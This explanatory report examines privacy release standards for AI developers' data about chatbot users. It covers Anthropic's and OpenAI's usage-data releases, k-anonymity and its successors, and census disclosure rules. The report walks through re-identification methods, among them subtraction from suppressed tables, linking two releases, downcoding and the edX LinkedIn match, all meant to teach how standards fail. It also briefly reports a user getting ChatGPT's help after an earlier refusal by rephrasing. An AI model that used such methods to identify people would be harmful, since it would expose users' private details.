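# Minimum-group-size release standards for AI developers' data about their users, and how such standards are enforced

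## What AI developers publish about their users, and what a release standard is

A release standard is a rule that data must satisfy before publication. The most familiar kind sets a minimum group size, the smallest number of people a published figure may describe. For example, if only three people in a town have a certain illness, the statistics office leaves that table cell blank. Census and health authorities have long used such rules because a figure about very few people can reveal something about each of them. Companies that build AI chatbots now publish figures about their users, along with written summaries, interview transcripts and reports on individual accounts. Each company sets its own thresholds.

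In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of studies in which a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put their own research questions to its usage data. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called sharing usage data "largely unprecedented in AI". Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations, none of which the outside researchers read. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, read them through a tool called Anthropic Insights and answered the researchers' questions about each one. Where the answers were open-ended, it grouped similar ones and wrote a short description of each group. The system dropped any group with too few users or conversations.

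Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the company decided what was safe to publish. Legal and privacy staff reviewed the design of each study. Employees then read every group description before the partners saw it, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.33% of them, depending on the study. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which also ran the program, made the final decision about what to share. Before the public release, Anthropic also gave the material to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more on offer, to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated phrases peculiar to that project. Anthropic said it would raise its minimums substantially in future studies.

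Anthropic was careful, but it also chose the minimum group size, wrote the list of harms that the Imperial team tested against, and kept the final decision regardless of what the team found. It promised to raise that number, but nothing outside the company stops it from lowering the minimum for a later release.

### The forms these releases take

Ruth, an invented user, illustrates the differences. She is 58 and the only large-animal vet in a thinly populated Nebraska county. For several weeks she has been asking a chatbot about a tremor in her right hand and about how to sell her practice before her clients hear of it.

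The simplest releases are tables of counts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps a public collection of them called Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, draws on messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, by the sender's stated age group, and by whether the sender's first name is typically masculine or feminine. If one of Ruth's messages about her hand fell into the sample, it would add one to the counts for practical guidance, ages 55 to 64, feminine names and Nebraska. In the notes to the first version of the dataset, OpenAI described a sample of 100,000 messages a month, random noise added to the totals, and a catch-all category for rare work activities, which it created "for privacy and robustness". OpenAI wrote in a Signals report that figures for areas smaller than a country appear only "where privacy thresholds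 allow", and it sets those thresholds itself. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) has a license that lets anyone copy, adapt and pass on the files, so the tables can't be recalled once they are published.

A cluster summary is a short description, written by a model, of a group of similar conversations. The August release consists of these summaries, with tallies. Ruth's conversation might be covered by a summary such as "users seeking advice on selling a professional practice because of ill health". With a table of counts, the company sets the categories beforehand and can check whether any is too narrow. With clusters, the model creates the categories as it goes, so the wording can include a revealing detail even when the group is large, which is how the Imperial team found its open-source project. A summary can also attribute to a group something its members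 never did. Anthropic's guidance to the researchers warned that descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one every time.

Full transcripts reveal more. Anthropic built a tool in which Claude conducts interviews, tested it on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, and published all the interviews with the participants' consent. Li (2026), a researcher at Northeastern University, then used scientists' interviews to identify the people who had given them, and described the method only in outline to avoid helping others repeat it. The same could happen to Ruth, because a vet describing her working day will mention the cattle, the driving and probably the county.

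Some releases fall between a transcript and a summary. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes remarks from a later and much larger round of interviews and gives each speaker's job and country. One speaker is a lawyer in Israel who fears losing the ability to read unaided, and another is a freelancer in the United States who went more than nine years with the wrong diagnosis. Israel has many thousands of lawyers, so job and country alone reveal little about who the lawyer is. The length of the freelancer's misdiagnosis narrows the possibilities much more than the job does.

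OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on single accounts when they catch people misusing their systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) devotes several pages to one ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI did not name the user, but colleagues in the same unit could probably tell whose account it was. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a single consultant for Mali's national security authorities who used Claude to build a system that gathers data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people.

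Ruth would appear in a report like this only if the company decided that she had abused the service. The report deliberately tells one person's story, so the group size is one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) justifies publication by saying that the company has "a responsibility to disclose" malicious use. People who never opened an account can also appear in these reports. OpenAI reproduced part of a scam gang's internal report listing the gang's victims, and OpenAI's own investigators chose what to black out.

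### What a release can reveal about one person

Microdata is data with one record per person, rather than tables of totals. Ruth's record might hold her age, postcode, job and the topics she raised, with her name removed. A company can hold microdata and publish only totals. For its June 2026 report on Claude's economic effects, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey respondents to their usage, taking up to 20 sessions from each. It then published charts in which it merged occupations with small samples "to ensure privacy". A set of interview transcripts is also microdata, in which each record is a very long piece of prose.

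Age, postcode and job are quasi-identifiers, details that do not name a person but can identify one in combination. Nebraska has plenty of 58-year-olds and a fair number of vets, but Ruth's county has only one 58-year-old large-animal vet. When such details sit in labeled columns, a publisher can coarsen them, turning 58 into "55 to 64" and the county into the state, until Ruth's record matches several others on those details. The formal version, k-anonymity, requires every record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others in the same release. Conversations have no labeled columns, and Ruth might mention details that nobody listed for coarsening, such as that the nearest neurologist is two hours away and that she is calling from a calving shed.

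Re-identification means linking a record or figure in a release to a particular person. A neighbor who has the file and has seen the practice's website could do it to Ruth in a few minutes. Under Anthropic's list of harms for the August release, an exact match isn't required. Narrowing the possibilities to a small set of real candidates can be enough, and how small depends on the subject. Anthropic treats disclosing that twenty identifiable people are seeking advice on ending a relationship as much worse than disclosing that twenty like swimming. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with any rule that sets one minimum group size for every subject.

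Attribute disclosure means learning a fact about a person from a release, even without finding that person's record. Suppose Ruth is one of six vets in her part of the state who used the chatbot last month, and a table of topics by occupation and region puts all six under "own health". A client who knows she used the chatbot that month can learn from the table that she asked about her health, without knowing which record is hers. A minimum group size of five would allow this table because the group has six people.

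The attacker need not be an expert. Anthropic based its imagined attacker on the British data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any publicly available resource. Anthropic also assumes that this person has the most capable AI models available. This matters for Ruth because the clues in her conversation are scattered and unremarkable on their own, and an attacker with a good model no longer has to read through everything to find them.

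### A duty to publish and a condition on publishing

A release standard sets conditions on any data an AI developer publishes about its users, whether by choice or because it has to. It doesn't require the developer to publish anything, so a developer that released no data would comply. A duty to publish is a separate obligation, which a law or contract could impose so that researchers and governments can see how people use AI systems.

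The main question about AI developers is what standard their releases must meet, but a standard interacts with any duty to publish, and much of the disagreement over whether a standard would do any good comes from that interaction. Anthropic published the August data by choice, and found the pilot slow and resource-intensive to run. Under a strict standard with no duty to publish, the easiest way to comply would be to stop publishing. Ruth might accept that if she cared only about secrecy, but these systems may also change her work, and Anthropic itself observes that a handful of labs hold the data on real-world use of AI. A duty to publish with no standard would give developers a legal reason to release tables they would otherwise have withheld to protect Ruth.

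A duty to publish would also need rules about withholding material for reasons unrelated to privacy, which privacy standards don't cover. In August Anthropic withheld some material for reasons that had little to do with whether anyone could identify a user. It redacted descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards, and it removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading results. It gave its partners a brief reason for each cluster it changed or removed. Even so, a developer free to label any awkward finding a privacy risk would have an excuse to withhold it. A fixed minimum group size has an advantage over case-by-case judgment here, because an outsider who knows the number can at least ask whether the company applied it.

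Both obligations differ from the rules on collecting, training on or selling user data, which govern what a company may do with Ruth's conversations internally or in private dealings with other firms. In the terms for its interviews, Anthropic lists research, product and model improvement, publication, and disclosure to outside researchers or journalists as uses of the data. In a separate notice, it promises to publish de-identified responses only in line with the choices people make during the session. A person could reasonably agree to some of these uses and refuse the rest, but in practice the permissions overlap. For METR's study of Claude's coding tool, Anthropic sampled only consumer users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, so users' choices about training determined whose sessions could be included in a public dataset.

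ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* reproduces a clause of OpenAI's policy that contains the same overlap. The clause lets the company strip identifying information from personal data and then "use and share this anonymous data for any purpose". Once the data counts as anonymous, the promises made to Ruth about her personal data no longer apply, so her protection depends almost entirely on the test for "anonymous", which OpenAI applies itself. A release standard would put that test in writing, at least for data that the company makes public.

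A minimum-group-size rule was made for tables and seems to suit them best. A cluster summary also describes a group, but its wording may reveal more than the group's size suggests. A transcript or an account report describes one person, so it would fail any minimum above one. Enforcing the rule would also be harder for cluster summaries than for tables. Anyone can see whether a published table has a blank cell, but only someone with access to the underlying accounts can check whether a summary is based on forty different people or four, and at present the people with that access work for the company that published it.

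## How a minimum-group-size rule works

k-anonymity turns a minimum group size into a property that a publisher can check in a file of microdata. It came out of a demonstration in the 1990s. The agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees believed that its patient records were anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, ZIP code, birth date and gender. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and only he lived in his ZIP code, so anyone with both files could pick out his medical records.

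Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, states the rule formally for a table T with quasi-identifiers Q. In symbols, every row t in T must satisfy

|{t′ ∈ T : t′[Q] = t[Q]}| ≥ k,

where t[Q] stands for row t's values in those columns and the left side counts the rows that match t, including t itself.

Samarati and Sweeney's *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (1998) explains why the test uses only the table. A publisher wants each row to fit at least k people in the outside world, but can't check that without knowing every other file a reader might hold. The paper shows that k matching rows are enough under two conditions, both of which publishers have broken: Q includes every column that a reader could find in combination elsewhere, and the original table has at most one row per person.

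### Ten users, from k = 1 to k = 3

Suppose a company wants to publish one row for each of ten chatbot users, including Ruth, the Nebraska vet. All ten are invented. The company removes the names before release, but they are shown below to make the example easier to follow. Age, ZIP code and job are the quasi-identifiers. The last column gives the subject each person raised most often.

| User | Age | ZIP code | Job | Main topic |
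|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 58 | 69210 | Vet | Own health |
| Dana | 55 | 69214 | Nurse | Own health |
| Luis | 52 | 69217 | Pharmacist | Own health |
| Maya | 34 | 68104 | Teacher | Job search |
| Owen | 37 | 68106 | Lecturer | Visa |
| Priya | 31 | 68107 | Librarian | Job search |
| Tom | 43 | 68502 | Electrician | Divorce |
| Neil | 47 | 68506 | Plumber | Gambling |
| Sara | 45 | 68508 | Roofer | Debt |
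| Frank | 83 | 69301 | Retired judge | Own health |

No two rows match on age, ZIP code and job, so k = 1. The company can coarsen values, which Samarati and Sweeney call generalizing, or suppress them. Putting ages into ten-year bands and dropping the last digit of the ZIP code still leaves k at 1, because Ruth, Dana and Luis have different jobs. Once the company also replaces each job with a sector, nine of the rows fall into three groups of three.

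Frank's row matches no other. The company could put him in Ruth's group, but all four rows would then have to read "50 and over", "69***" and a label broad enough to cover both medicine and law. It deletes his row instead, and the resulting table has k = 3.

| Group (names not published) | Age | ZIP code | Job | Topics in the three rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Dana, Luis | 50–59 | 6921* | Health | Own health, own health, own health |
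| Maya, Owen, Priya | 30–39 | 6810* | Education | Job search, visa, job search |
| Tom, Neil, Sara | 40–49 | 6850* | Trades | Divorce, gambling, debt |

A researcher can no longer compare vets with nurses. Nobody in the file is over 59, and the share of users who mostly asked about their own health has dropped from four in ten to three in nine. Deletion removes people with unusual combinations of details, so the remaining file describes a more ordinary population than the real one. To limit the damage, Samarati and Sweeney looked for "minimal" generalizations, which distort the data no more than is needed to reach the minimum group size, k. This approach is sensible, but it was later found to leak information.

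### When a whole group shares the same secret

As in the earlier example of the six vets, Ruth's neighbor can learn that she asked about her own health without finding her row, because all three people in her group did.

Everyone in a group can have the same sensitive value by chance alone, and this can happen often. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of 60,000 people in groups of five, with a sensitive column that has three equally likely values and no connection to the other columns. The chance that the other four members of a group share the first one's value is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore have a single value, which reveals the sensitive value of about 740 people in a file that satisfies k = 5.

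Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive column. They gave several ways to measure this. One uses entropy, which is higher when a group's values are more evenly spread:

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ,

where p(s) is the share of the group with value s. Tom's group has three topics with a third each, so its entropy is exactly log 3 and it meets the test for ℓ = 3. Maya's group contains two different topics but fails at ℓ = 2, because two of its three members were looking for work: its entropy is 0.64 and log 2 is 0.69. The entropy of Ruth's group is zero.

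The company could fix Ruth's group by merging it with Tom's. The merged group would have six people aged 40 to 59 in health or the trades. Half of them asked about their own health, so the neighbor would have an even chance of being right about Ruth. The ZIP code would be shortened to 6****, which covers four states. A higher ℓ also protects against readers who already know something about a person in the data. An acquaintance who knows that Tom has no debts still can't tell whether he asked about divorce or gambling, and needs ℓ − 1 such facts to be sure.

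ℓ-diversity is sometimes impossible to reach. If 90% of a clinic's patients have heart problems, at least one group will be at least 90% heart patients however the clinic arranges them. It also ignores how a group compares with everyone else. Ninghui Li (2007) and two colleagues proposed t-closeness to deal with that. A group meets it if the distance between the distribution of sensitive values in the group and the distribution in the whole table is no more than a threshold t. They measured the distance with the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. Dosselmann, Sadeqi and Hamilton (2019), in *A Tutorial on Computing t-Closeness*, work through the arithmetic for numbers as well as categories.

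If all topics count as equally far apart, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Own health accounts for a third of the nine published rows but all of Ruth's group, so her group's distance is 2/3. Tom's group is also at 2/3, although its three members all asked about different topics. Anyone who places Tom in that group learns that he has one of three troubles that nobody outside it raised. Merging the two groups reduces the distance to 1/3. At t = 0, every group would have the same mix of topics as the whole table, so the file would show no connection between what people do and what they ask about. That connection is usually what the researcher wanted to know about.

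### When a reader compares two releases

Suppose the company publishes the same nine rows again for a team that studies age. This time it leaves out ZIP code and job, and groups ages into fifteen-year bands. Four rows are in the 30–44 band, with the topics job search (twice), visa and divorce. Five are in the 45–59 band, with the topics own health (three times), gambling and debt. On its own, this release also satisfies k = 3.

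A colleague knows that Tom is a 43-year-old electrician in Lincoln. The original release shows that he asked about divorce, gambling or debt, and the new one shows that he asked about a job, a visa or divorce. Only divorce is in both, so the colleague learns that Tom asked about it. Divorce appears once in each release, so even someone who doesn't know Tom can tell that the two rows belong to the same person. Together, the rows describe a tradesperson aged 40 to 44 in ZIP codes 6850*, and no other row fits that description.

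Sweeney described this attack along with two defenses. When preparing a later release, the publisher can treat every column of the earlier one as a quasi-identifier, including the sensitive column, or it can build the later release from the earlier one instead of from the raw data, so that no value becomes more specific. With the second defense, if the earlier release used an age band of 40–49, the company could widen it to 30–49 but could not split it. Updating a dataset as people join and leave requires the same care, since each update is another release about many of the same people. Both defenses assume that one publisher controls all the releases, but Sweeney noted that data holders usually act separately, with incomplete knowledge of what others have published.

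### When a reader fills in a blank by subtraction

The company now publishes a table showing how many of the ten users asked mostly about their own health, and it leaves any count of one or two blank.

| ZIP codes | Users asking about own health |
|---|---|
| 681** | 0 |
| 685** | 0 |
| 692** | 3 |
| 693** | (blank) |
| Total | 4 |

The blank must be 1. Frank is the only user in that area, so a neighbor who knows he uses the chatbot now knows what he asked about, even though the company deleted his row from the other file.

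The usual fix is complementary suppression, which means blanking more cells so that readers can't calculate the missing numbers. If the company also blanks the 3, a reader knows only that the two missing numbers add up to 4. But the nine-row file is already public and lists three people in ZIP codes 6921* who asked about their own health, so the reader can fill in the 3 and subtract to get 1 again. The company has to withhold the total instead, here and in everything else it publishes. Even then, a reader knows that a blank stands for one or two people, because the company prints zeros.

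When a table has subtotals by month, age and region, the publisher has to check each blank against every sum that includes it. Sweeney describes the general policy as withholding sensitive information and everything that would let a reader infer it, and warns that this can leave statistics "practically useless".

### The objection that k-anonymity need not stop singling out

European data protection law treats data as anonymous only if, among other things, nobody can use it to single a person out. The regulators' advisory body concluded that k-anonymity removes that risk. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) defined singling out mathematically and concluded that k-anonymity does not remove the risk.

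In Cohen and Nissim's definition, an attacker writes a description that is either true or false of any given person, and isolates someone if exactly one person in the original data fits it. This can happen by chance. Among 365 random people, the description "born on March 15" fits exactly one with probability 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴, or about 37%. Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack as successful only when the description is so specific that it would almost never isolate anyone by chance.

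A k-anonymous release gives the attacker most of a description that fits exactly one person. To keep the data useful, the publisher describes each group in as much detail as it can, and only a small group of people fits each description. The attacker then adds a condition that about one person in k meets. For Ruth's group of three, the result could be "a health worker in their fifties in ZIP codes 6921*, born between January and April". The chance that exactly one of the three was born in those months is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)², or 44%, and it falls toward 37% as k grows. In a file with dozens of columns, the group's description may be so narrow that a random person would almost never fit it, yet the attacker isolates someone more than a third of the time using only the release.

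This attacker doesn't know anyone's name and can't tell which guesses worked. Cohen later conceded that such attacks can be "unsatisfying". The two authors argue that a method claimed to anonymize any data against any attacker should at least withstand a weak one. Altman, Cohen and Nissim (2021) presented the argument to lawyers, concluding that some k-anonymous methods may allow singling out, contrary to the regulators' guidance. The review article *Anonymization* attributes part of the disagreement to a difference in focus. The law is concerned with whether particular data are anonymous in their context, while the formal definitions concern whether a method is safe whatever the data. The result shows that the guidance was too confident, but not that any particular table would let a reader identify Ruth.

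Cohen and Nissim also found that each exact count is safe by their definition when published alone, but enough counts together can let an attacker isolate a person almost every time. The number needed grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of people in the data, so a large set of tables could reach it. Differential privacy, which adds noise to keep privacy loss under a set limit, does meet their definition.

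### Downcoding

Defenders of k-anonymity could still argue that, if the problem is misjudging which columns are quasi-identifiers, a cautious publisher can treat every column as one. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness then reduce to plain k-anonymity, because no separate sensitive column remains. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) attacks k-anonymity in this strictest form.

The attack, called downcoding, recovers some of the detail that the publisher removed. It exploits minimality, the policy of generalizing no more than necessary. For example, suppose a publisher wants k = 2 for a table of four people, two old and two young. The release shows everyone's age but hides whether each of the old people is rich. If both or neither had been rich, their rows would already have matched and the publisher would not have needed to hide their wealth, so exactly one of them must be rich.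 Similarly, if Ruth, Dana and Luis had all been vets, a minimal publisher would have left "vet" in the table, so the label "health" shows that at least one of them was not a vet.

These small leaks can add up in files with many columns. Suppose nine people in a group of ten are typical and one is unusual in many respects. The publisher has to widen the range of values in each column where the unusual person differs from the rest, so the widened columns show how that person is unusual. Cohen proved that for data clustered in roughly this way, an attacker can almost always recover finer values in at least three-eighths of the columns for a fixed share of the people in the file. For a more contrived kind of data, the attacker can recover finer values in every column of every row, with an arbitrarily small chance of failure.

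Cohen proved that vulnerable data exist but left open whether downcoding works on real releases. The attack only works if the publisher's method is truly minimal, and Cohen knew of no free anonymization software that guarantees this. The proof is therefore weak evidence of how much danger Ruth is in. It matters more to someone writing a standard, because the safety of a k-anonymous file depends on the distribution of the data, which the rule doesn't require the publisher to check.

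### The edX course data

Cohen's paper also contains a practical attack. Harvard and MIT had collected data on 597,692 people who registered for 17 of their courses on edX, an online learning platform, and wanted to share it with outside researchers. US law protects student records, so the universities' lawyers worked on the release with academic experts in privacy and statistics. They chose k = 5. In its guidance, the Education Department called three the absolute minimum and mentioned five or ten as safer options.

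The published file covered 476,532 students, after the team removed 121,160 others, or 20.3% of the original total, to meet the rule. The team applied k = 5 separately to several sets of columns. One set was the combination of courses a student had taken. Each course also had its own set, made up of gender, birth year, country, enrollment in that course and number of forum posts in it. The team accepted that a reader might know any of these details but never tested them all together. When Cohen did, 7.1% of the students were unique and 15.3% were in groups smaller than five. Many students had left their gender, birth year or education blank, which makes a match less certain. Allowing for that, 1.9% of the students, more than 9,000 people, were still unique.

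The file even broke the rule on one of the sets the team had tested, since 245 students had a unique combination of courses. Cohen suspects that the team enforced k = 5 on the courses and later deleted rows to meet the rule on the other sets, which shrank groups that had already passed.

To test whether an outsider could identify students in the edX file, Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of a LinkedIn recruiting service. People list their course certificates on LinkedIn, and the edX team had treated neither certificates nor level of education as quasi-identifiers. Cohen picked 135 students who were unique on their certificates plus at most one of gender, birth year and location, searched for matching profiles and found them for three. The edX file showed that each of the three had also enrolled in a course and not finished it, which their profiles did not reveal. The university's ethics board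 had ruled out contacting the students, so Cohen could only estimate the confidence in the matches, at 90–95%.

Three out of 135 is a small share, and the larger figures count people who are only potentially identifiable. The case is still strong evidence against the rule as experts apply it, because the release was careful and legally supervised, and the attack needed no special skill. After Cohen reported the first match, Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

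### More columns make smaller groups

The edX team could have prevented some of this by testing more columns together, but every added column makes a group-size rule harder to meet. Ten age bands, fifty states and twenty kinds of work make 10,000 combinations, so a file of 100,000 people would average ten people in each. Adding month of birth raises the number of combinations to 120,000, and the average falls below one.

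Combining attributes also makes more people unique in real data. Samarati and Sweeney reported that 12% of the 54,805 voters on the Cambridge voter list had a unique birth date. The combination of birth date and gender was unique for 29%, birth date and five-digit ZIP code for 69%, and birth date and full postal code for 97%. In the edX file, 6.7% of students would be unique to an acquaintance who knew their age, gender, location and courses. If the acquaintance also knew their education, 8.7% would be unique, and the share in groups smaller than five would rise from 14.6% to 20.6%.

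Each new column tends to split people into smaller groups, so the publisher has to remove detail elsewhere to keep the same minimum group size. Three people chosen at random give the same answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question a quarter of the time. With ten such questions, unrelated to one another, all three match on every answer about once in a million. To keep all ten columns with a minimum group size of three (k = 3), a publisher must blank most of the answers or delete most of the records.

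### k has to count people

Samarati and Sweeney's proof assumes at most one row per person, but many datasets have one row per event. The edX file had 641,138 rows for 476,532 students, because each row represented one student in one course. An ID number linked each student's rows. Five matching rows within a course meant five students, but a reader could use the ID numbers to assemble each student's full record across courses, and many of those records matched no other student's. The problem became visible only after Cohen combined the rows by student.

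The mistake is easier to make with chatbot data because one person may start dozens of conversations a week. If the company publishes a row for each conversation and Ruth asks about her hand three times, the file will contain three identical rows for a health worker in her fifties in ZIP codes 6921*. These rows satisfy k = 3 even though all of them are Ruth's. ℓ-diversity can fail in the same way. If Ruth also asks about selling her practice and about a lawsuit, her rows would look like they came from a varied group.

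The company can fix this by counting distinct accounts instead of rows, or by keeping one row per account. Anthropic's filter for its August release avoids the simplest version of the error by dropping groups with too few users as well as groups with too few conversations. But one person can have several accounts. If Ruth has one for work and another at home, she counts twice toward the minimum, and a group of three accounts may contain only two people.

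## How census and statistical agencies came to control releases

By the time the edX team wrote rules for a single file, statistical agencies had spent decades writing rules for everything they publish. The best documented case is the United States Census Bureau, which began with no secrecy.

### From public posting to Title 13

According to the Census Bureau's history *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the laws for the censuses of 1790 to 1840 required local officials to post the returns in "two of the most important places" in each district so that people could correct mistakes, and few people objected.

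Businesses received confidentiality before individuals did. Response to the 1820 census of manufactures was so poor that Congress left manufactures out of the 1830 census. When it restored the questions in 1840, it told officials to treat businesses' answers as "strictly confidential". The public posting of individuals' returns stopped with the 1850 census, when the Secretary of the Interior also rebuked officials who had exposed people's affairs "merely to gratify curiosity". From 1880, census takers swore an oath of secrecy and risked a $500 fine for breaking it. Even so, the 1890 law let local officials buy lists of residents, with name, sex, age, birthplace and race, at 25 cents per hundred names.

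In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with taxes, army service or law enforcement, and that nobody could be harmed by answering it. But the law barred the Census Bureau only from publishing data that identified a business, not data that identified a person, and it left the release of personal records to the director's discretion. During the First World War the Bureau gave copies of individual records to the Justice Department and local draft boards, including in cases against men arrested for draft evasion. A law that Davis's history of census policy dates to 1919 made unauthorized disclosure of personal data a felony, but the director could still authorize releases. A year later, when the Justice Department wanted citizenship information from Toledo, Ohio, for deportation cases, government lawyers again left the decision to the director.

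In 1929 Congress extended strict confidentiality to individuals. The Women's Bureau, another federal agency, soon asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women living in Rochester, New York, and the Attorney General ruled that the Census Bureau could not provide them.

The 1929 protection held until March 1942. Anderson and Seltzer, two scholars of census history, traced how Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act set it aside and let the Commerce Secretary hand over individual records. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported their finding that the Bureau had helped lobby for the act, which expired in 1947. In August 1943 the Secret Service, investigating threats against the president, asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes documents showing that census officials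 released the information seven days later. Seltzer inferred from the speed that they had done this before, which is plausible but unproven.

For decades the Bureau had said that it gave the War Department no names for the internment of Japanese Americans on the West Coast. That may be literally true, because the Secret Service list covered a city elsewhere. But the Bureau did provide tables. Early in 1942 one of its statisticians moved to California and used a duplicate set of punch cards to count Japanese Americans in areas as small as tracts and city blocks. A government report later called the 1940 census data the most important source of information for the evacuation.

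Those tables named nobody, and a minimum group size would not have prevented their release. A block with two hundred Japanese American residents would pass any plausible threshold, and the army needed to know only which blocks to search. A minimum group size makes it harder to identify one person within a group, but it does not protect people who are in danger because they belong to the group. An AI developer's table showing which districts ask most about immigration status would pose the same problem, no matter how many users each figure included.

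In 1954 Congress codified the 1929 law as Title 13 of the United States Code, which still governs the Census Bureau. *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board* (McKenna, 2019) quotes Title 13's central provision, Section 9. Under it, the Bureau may use what people tell it only for statistics, may not publish anything from which a reader can identify a particular person or business, and may let only sworn staff see individual answers. Title 13 sets no minimum group size. It prohibits identification and leaves the Bureau to work out which tables and files would allow it.

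Title 13 covers only the Census Bureau. In 2002 Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which protects information that any federal agency collects for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. A 2018 law renewed and expanded it. *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*, a 2024 rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists the four duties that the 2018 law gave statistical agencies. One is to protect the trust of the people who supply the information. The other three concern producing relevant, accurate and objective statistics, so an agency cannot meet its obligations by publishing nothing.

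### Turning "can be identified" into numbers

The earliest release rules were informal. In the 1920s, specialists looked over the Census Bureau's business tables before publication and removed any number that seemed suspicious. Tables about people posed little risk of identifying anyone at first, because the 1930 census reports described no area smaller than about 5,000 people and combined few characteristics at a time. In 1951 the Bureau acquired an electronic computer, which made detailed combinations easier to produce. Programmers could also set a minimum number of times a characteristic had to appear before the Bureau would publish it.

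Microdata needed a different kind of rule. Beginning with the 1960 census, the Bureau published samples of individual records with names and detailed locations removed. Sampling also protects people, because a neighbor can't be sure that a given person is in the file. The Bureau added a population floor, the minimum number of residents an area must have to be identified in a microdata file. The floor was 100,000 in the files from the 1990 and 2000 censuses.

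Ruth, the vet, lives in a county with far fewer than 100,000 people, so the Bureau would merge it with its neighbors until the combined area reached that floor. Nebraska has about two million residents, so no file could divide it into more than about twenty areas. Suppose four women in Ruth's area are vets aged 58, and a file that samples one person in twenty includes exactly one of them. A client who finds that record has one chance in four of having found Ruth. If she were the only such vet in the area and were in the sample, the match would be certain. The floor applies to the total population, not to the number of people who resemble her, so it makes a unique match less likely but doesn't rule it out.

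The Bureau therefore uses other rules alongside the floor. *Challenges Facing the Disclosure Review Board at Census* (Wisniewski and Newman, 2016) lists those for public microdata. Every published category must contain at least 10,000 people nationwide, so a file might list "vet" as an occupation but probably not "large-animal vet". Staff replace the highest half-percent of values, such as very large incomes, with a single code. More detail in one column can also require less in another. For 2000 the Bureau planned one file with 100,000-person areas and another with fuller personal characteristics, in which every area had to have at least 400,000 people.

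When a customer pays for a special table, the Bureau may require at least three actual respondents behind each cell and at least 50 behind the whole table. It also rounds the counts. Zero stays zero, any count from 1 to 7 becomes 4, and larger counts go to the nearest multiple of five. In the earlier table of users who asked about their own health, Ruth's area had three, the retired judge Frank's had one, and the total was four. After rounding, all three figures would read 4, so a reader could no longer recover the true counts by subtraction. Frank would still be exposed, because his neighbor knows that he is the only user in his area, and any number other than zero shows that he asked. Under the 50-person minimum, however, the Bureau would not publish the table, because it covers only ten users.

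### Three firms' sales and the p-percent rule

Business statistics need another test, because a total can reveal one company's figure even when several companies contribute to it. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, the federal government's survey of these methods, was first published in 1994. Its chapter *Methods for Tabular Data* separates tables that count people or firms from tables that add up an amount, such as sales. The amounts are usually sensitive, but the number of firms in a cell usually is not, since anyone can look up which firms exist.

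Suppose three firms sell cattle vaccine in Ruth's area, with annual sales of $100,000, $40,000 and $6,000. The Bureau wants to publish the total of $146,000. The second firm can subtract its own $40,000 and learn that its two competitors sold $106,000 between them. If it guesses that the leader sold all of that, its estimate is only 6% too high.

The p-percent rule prevents estimates this close. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency may publish T only when

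T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁.

The left side is the total minus the sales of the two largest firms, which equals the second firm's error when it guesses the largest firm's sales. With p set at 10, the remainder has to be at least $10,000. It is $6,000, so the Bureau withholds the total. If the smallest firm had sold $15,000, the total would have passed. The agency needs to check only the second firm's guess about the first, because every other firm's guess about a competitor is less accurate in percentage terms. If the agency is concerned that two firms will pool what they know, it subtracts the three largest contributions instead of two.

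A rule requiring at least three contributors would have allowed publication of the original total. It does block the worst case, a cell with two firms, where each can calculate the other's sales exactly. The p-percent rule also blocks that cell, because nothing remains after subtracting both firms' sales from the total, and it blocks a cell with fifty firms if one of them makes nearly all the sales.

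Withholding a total also calls for complementary suppression, and in large tables the Bureau uses optimization software to choose the extra cells.

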